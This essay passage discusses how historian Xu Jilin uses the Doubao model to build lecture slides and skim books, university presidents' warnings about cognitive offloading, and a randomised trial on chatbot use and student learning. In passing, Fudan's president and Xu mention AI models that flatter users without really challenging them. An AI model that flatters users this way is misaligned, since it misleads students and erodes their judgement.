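Xu insists on designing his essays himself, but he lets Doubao do much of the design work for his lectures. In his September essay, he explains how he made the slides for a new course he taught in the spring term of 2026 on the inner world of modern Chinese intellectuals.

### A lecture made with Doubao

He starts by adding two "skills", open-source packages from the code-sharing site GitHub, to Doubao. He then gives Doubao the course material he keeps on his computer, including his own papers, reference works, video links and historical pictures, and Doubao sorts it into a structured guide. One skill, humanize-ppt, uses the guide to write a page-by-page outline of the lecture in a fixed order of background, tension, method, evidence and conclusion. The other, guizang-ppt-skill, turns the outline into web pages that he can present from.

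Xu checks the result page by page. He corrects errors of content, adjusts the colours and the proportions of the pictures, and compares this to inspecting goods before they leave the factory. If he has already written out a lecture, he gives Doubao the script and specifies the number of slides. He has found that without a set number, the model either pads the lecture or condenses it too much. Doubao also chooses the pictures, so he checks that they are accurate and looks for omissions.

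Checking the pictures matters more than it may seem. A photograph of the wrong writer looks as good on a slide as the right one, and students will believe it because their professor showed it to them. Xu probably knows the period well enough to catch most such errors. A young lecturer taking over the course would find them much harder to catch, and would also learn less than by making the slides by hand, which requires working out every date and caption.

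### Who decides the order

Xu thinks a humanities lecture needs reliable content, fresh views and a well-ordered structure. He writes that structure and logic are AI's strength, so teachers can safely leave these to it and spend the time they save on the content, which they have to work on themselves.

This is hard to reconcile with his rule for essays, that the final structure must be the writer's own and show a personal style. In history, the structure is part of the argument. Suppose two lecturers' slides contain the same facts about the writers of the New Culture movement, who attacked Confucian tradition in the 1910s and 1920s. If one lecturer groups the writers by generation, students will tend to explain their ideas by what they lived through together. If the other groups them by their attitude to the state, writers of the same age may end up on opposite sides, and generation will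 explain much less.

Xu has a partial defence. When he hands over a finished script, he has already decided the order, and Doubao only divides it into pages. He may also mean only the conventions of a clear talk, which anyone can use. But neither defence applies when Doubao builds a course from a folder of material, because the model then sets the order of the ideas, and its fixed outline suits one kind of lecture best. An early slide on "tension" works better for a quarrel between two thinkers than for one man's slow change of mind over thirty years of diaries. Xu could easily remove the inconsistency by writing down the order of his claims before Doubao plans the slides.

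### Skimming and close reading

Publishers send Xu more books than he can read closely. He has AI extract each book's main views and framework, decides from these whether it deserves a careful reading, and shelves the rest. He sees a forerunner in Shen Changwen, the late editor of the magazine *Dushu* (读书, "Reading"), who used to say that one could go without reading books but not without reading *Dushu*.

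Xu accepts using AI to read books only as a form of skimming. When he really likes a book, he says, he has to read it himself, because AI gives only the framework and the main thread, and readers must savour the details themselves.

But if a summary leaves out the details, it is a poor guide to books whose value lies in them. Xu would shelve unread a study with an ordinary thesis and a marvellous set of letters. He could avoid missing some of these books by also reading a few pages from the middle. Still, a busy professor without AI might only glance at the blurb and the table of contents, and he would learn more from a good summary.

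The rule suits students less well. Xu knows the earlier books on Chinese liberalism, so he can often tell from a new book's thesis whether it adds anything. A first-year student can't, and by following the rule she might skip the books that would teach her to judge.

She may also lose the patience for close reading. In *AI时代 人文教育如何守住“不可替代性”* ("How humanities education can stay irreplaceable in the age of AI"), Li Ruixuan and Wang Jingxuan (2026) interviewed Olga Akimova, who teaches at Moscow University's business school. After about two years of using AI, one of her students struggled to sit through a lecture or read a book. He told her that both contained too much extra information, and that AI could fit a ninety-minute class on two pages. That extra information includes the details that Xu wants people to savour. This is one student's story, and AI may not be the only cause. Richard Peña,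 an emeritus professor of film at Columbia University, told the same reporters that many students can't finish a ninety-minute film.

### From Xu's habits to a policy for students

Xu's September essay is about teachers' work and proposes no rules for coursework, examinations or humanities degrees. His advice in Hangzhou in July, to bring one's own question and framework to the model, applies to anyone who writes. Any policy for students attributed to him is therefore an inference from what he recommends for himself.

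Xu would probably not support a ban on AI, since he expects people who avoid it to fall behind. A history department that shared his view that questions are worth more than answers would give marks for the question and the framework as well as for the finished essay. A student might hand in a one-page outline written before she used AI, and later explain to her teacher which of the model's suggestions she rejected. In *Xu Jilin on Traditional Chinese Culture*, Xu's reason for studying history is that good knowledge gives life meaning, which does not depend on how well a machine writes essays.

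Universities already have trouble telling what a finished essay proves about a student. Jiang Yifan (2026) interviewed more than thirty students, teachers and people in the AI industry over five months for *模型一代* ("The Model Generation"), and reports that one person produced four acceptable papers in a week. Teachers have responded with closed-book examinations, face-to-face spot checks and checks for AI use, but the models change faster than the rules. A closed-book examination shows what students know without help, but gives them no time to develop a question of their own. Talking to a student about her essay comes closer to what Xu values, though a teacher with two hundred students can't do it often.

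澎湃新闻 reported that history teachers at the Fudan workshop in October discussed "AI-resistant" assignments, a history version of the MBTI personality test and a game about the Saharan gold trade. Next year's models may be able to do an assignment that this year's can't, so teachers would have to keep redesigning it.

Zhang Lifen, a professor of journalism at Fudan, relies on disclosure instead. He encourages his students to use all kinds of AI tools, but in every assignment they must describe how they used the tools and reflect on the ethical dilemmas they faced. Li Xiangru (2026) reports this in *为何AI成了开学季校长致辞中的高频词* ("Why AI became a frequent word in presidents' start-of-term addresses"), an article for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily (文汇报). Xu gives a similar account of his own method in the September essay, but he doesn't say whether his co-written articles include one.

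Chen Renren (2026), in *AI时代更需要人文教育* ("The age of AI needs humanistic education even more"), imagines a teacher and a student using AI for every step of homework. The teacher sets it, the student does it, the teacher marks it, the student revises it and the teacher grades it, all with AI. Chen asks what any of this has to do with either of them. Xu's lectures are far from this, because he supplies the material and checks the slides. But a student who has Doubao summarise slides that Doubao made is partway to Chen's scenario.

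### Before the judgement is there

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, and possibly losing the skill the work would have trained. Xu already has these skills, because he made slides by hand, wrote books and read closely for decades before he gave any of this work to a model. A student who copies his method may be delegating work she hasn't yet learned to do.

Xu doesn't discuss this problem, but his remarks suggest it. He writes that AI does mediocre work for mediocre people and that the better its users are, the more they get out of it. He also expects users to know at least what they don't want, and beginners often don't know that. His advice to be an architect raises the same problem, because architects spend years learning to draw and calculate before they are put in charge of a building.

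Yurii Nesterov, a winner of the Gauss Prize for applied mathematics, told new students at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, that the ability to ask good questions comes from thinking, solid learning, experience of life and imagination. If he is right, students can't leave answering to AI and learn only to ask questions, because they need to have worked through many answers to know which questions are still open.

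Min Xuefei, who teaches Portuguese at Peking University, thinks AI is widening the gap between students. According to the summary of her view in *激进的“AI进课堂”，正把教育异化为一场形式主义表演* ("The radical push for AI in the classroom is turning education into an empty performance"; 文化纵横, 2026), good students can achieve more with AI, while those without self-discipline do worse. Jiang adds that paid models could make students more unequal. Min draws on experience and gives no measurements, but her account agrees with Xu's statement that AI rewards users who are already good.

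There is a case for letting beginners use AI early. Xu values a partner who is always available and never impatient, and students who are shy or whose parents never went to university may need one more than he does. Yu Yue of the Yuelu Academy uses AI in her humanities teaching, but in the collection on 凤凰网 she writes that teachers must keep reminding students not to give up their initiative and subjecthood in thinking. A tool would help students keep that initiative if it explained a difficult passage and then asked them to interpret the next one, but not if it interpreted both.

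In his lecture *What Are Universities For When AI Can Think?*, the philosopher Herman Cappelen (2026) of the University of Hong Kong argues that nobody else can decide for you what you, on reflection, take to be true, good or your own. This is a reason to make students form their own views even if AI thinks better than they do. It also gives Xu's claim that people must make the final decision a firmer basis than the specialist's superior knowledge, because it would hold even if AI surpassed every specialist. But the argument depends heavily on the words "on reflection". A student can sincerely adopt the conclusion of an essay she doesn't understand, and she will be unable to defend it when someone objects, so universities have to teach students to reflect before relying on them to do so.

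### What university presidents told new students

In September 2026 many university presidents spoke about AI at their opening ceremonies. Jin Li, the president of Fudan, cited a survey in which almost all new students had used AI tools and nearly 80% used them habitually. He warned them about cognitive offloading, which weakens critical thinking when people want only ready-made answers. He also warned about "false mastery", in which people think they have learned something they can't work out alone, and about models that flatter users without really challenging them.

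Xu shares the worry about flattery, but he thinks a user can deal with it by correcting the model. False mastery is harder to deal with because users don't know they have it. Xu gives no test for it, but a simple one would be to close the laptop and explain the argument to someone else.

*高校校长为何集体忧虑AI* ("Why university presidents are all worried about AI"), an article by 科技日报 (2026), reports that Gao Song, the president of Peking University, also worried about habit. He said that people who rely on machine answers without asking whether they are true or where they come from become lazy thinkers and lose their creativity. Christopher Eisgruber of Princeton joked that he could put his speech online and let students read an AI summary. He fears that AI will tempt people to skip the process that makes learning possible. Xu skips that process for most of the books he receives, but he has been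 through it many times before.

Ma Yugang, the president of Xu's university, came closest to Xu's view. He told students to decide for themselves what algorithms are for, and said that AI can organise material, write first drafts and improve their logic but can't make the leap from confusion to insight for them. That last point is right about learning, since a student doesn't understand an idea just because a model has worked it out. But like Xu's claim about innovation, it is too strong as a claim about AI in general, given AI's recent results in mathematics.

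Jiang Lan of the Beijing Institute of Technology advised students to verify everything AI produces, to keep at least half of each day free of AI, and not to use it for core innovation, closed-book examinations or secret material.

The half-day rule is easy to remember, and it would at least show students whether they can still work alone. But it limits hours rather than tasks. A student could do all her writing with AI in the morning and play basketball in the afternoon, keeping the rule without practising any of the skills it should protect. The rule would work better if she used the AI-free hours to read and plan her essay.

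Jiang's ban on AI in core innovation conflicts with Xu's practice of asking a model for ideas before he has a framework. His practice is probably less risky for an experienced scholar than for a student.

### Zhang Taofu and the "colonised" student

In a Beijing News interview, *大学要尽其所能，防止学生被AI“殖民”* ("Universities must do all they can to stop AI from 'colonising' students"), Zhang Taofu (2026), a senior professor at Fudan, asks what universities should do if students can't protect themselves. Zhang argues that most university teaching still passes on existing knowledge. Teachers used to know far more than their students, but AI has narrowed or even closed that gap. Students can now gain knowledge without the university, so it must concentrate on higher abilities.

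Zhang expects AI to divide people into a small group who use it to raise their own intelligence and a majority who follow its directions or even become its captives. He describes the majority as "colonised" (殖民). Xu similarly divides people into those who have a mind of their own and those who don't, but he addresses individuals and leaves it to them to join the first group. Zhang thinks preventing the division is part of a university's job.

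To do that, Zhang wants every university to sort uses of AI into three lists: forbidden, allowed with approval, and free. He says that teachers and students often don't know what counts as misconduct, and that teachers judge similar cases differently. He also wants students to have a right to know about the AI their university uses, a right to choose, and a way to appeal against biased AI assessment. The right to choose is hard to reconcile with Xu's warning that people who don't use AI will fall behind, since few students would opt out if they expected that to ruin their careers.

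His list of what people may hand over to AI is less convincing. It includes calculation, search, memory, combining information, and low- and middle-level reasoning. The aim is to give students more time for higher-order thinking and for practical, moral and communal abilities. But higher-order thinking in history draws on the skills he would hand over. A student who remembers no dates won't notice that a model has described someone responding to a book published ten years later. Zhang's list suits graduates better than first-year students, and a university could adapt it by adding tasks as students show that they can do them alone.

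Zhang also says, citing unnamed research, that AI can imitate only 10% of human intelligence. It is unclear how anyone could measure that, but his proposals don't depend on it, because a skill can be worth training in people even if machines have it too. Schools still teach arithmetic, for example, though machines can do it.

### When the tool is taken away

Teachers can find out whether students have learned to think for themselves by letting them practise with AI and then taking it away. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, did this in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the tool, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. After a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, some students practised with only their books and notes, some with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a version that gave teacher-designed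 hints without giving the answer. All of them then took an exam without AI.

During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. In the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well. Many students had used the ordinary chatbot to get answers. The hints largely prevented the harm, but the advantage students had during practice did not last.

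GPT-4, now an old model, often got these problems wrong. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, so the size of the loss might differ today. But a student who copies a correct answer still misses the practice, so better models alone would not remove the danger.

The experiment tested whether students could solve problems alone, which is only part of what Xu means by subjecthood. The examination did not test whether they could ask a good question or reject a model's bad suggestion. A closer test of Xu's advice would have some history students write an outline before using AI and others write one after using it, then compare the essays both groups later wrote without AI.

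Bastani and colleagues also asked students how much they had learned. Those who used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less than the others, although they did worse on the exam. Xu tells users to hold on to their subjecthood, but students who can't tell that they are losing a skill won't know when to follow his advice. They need a teacher who regularly makes them work without the tool.
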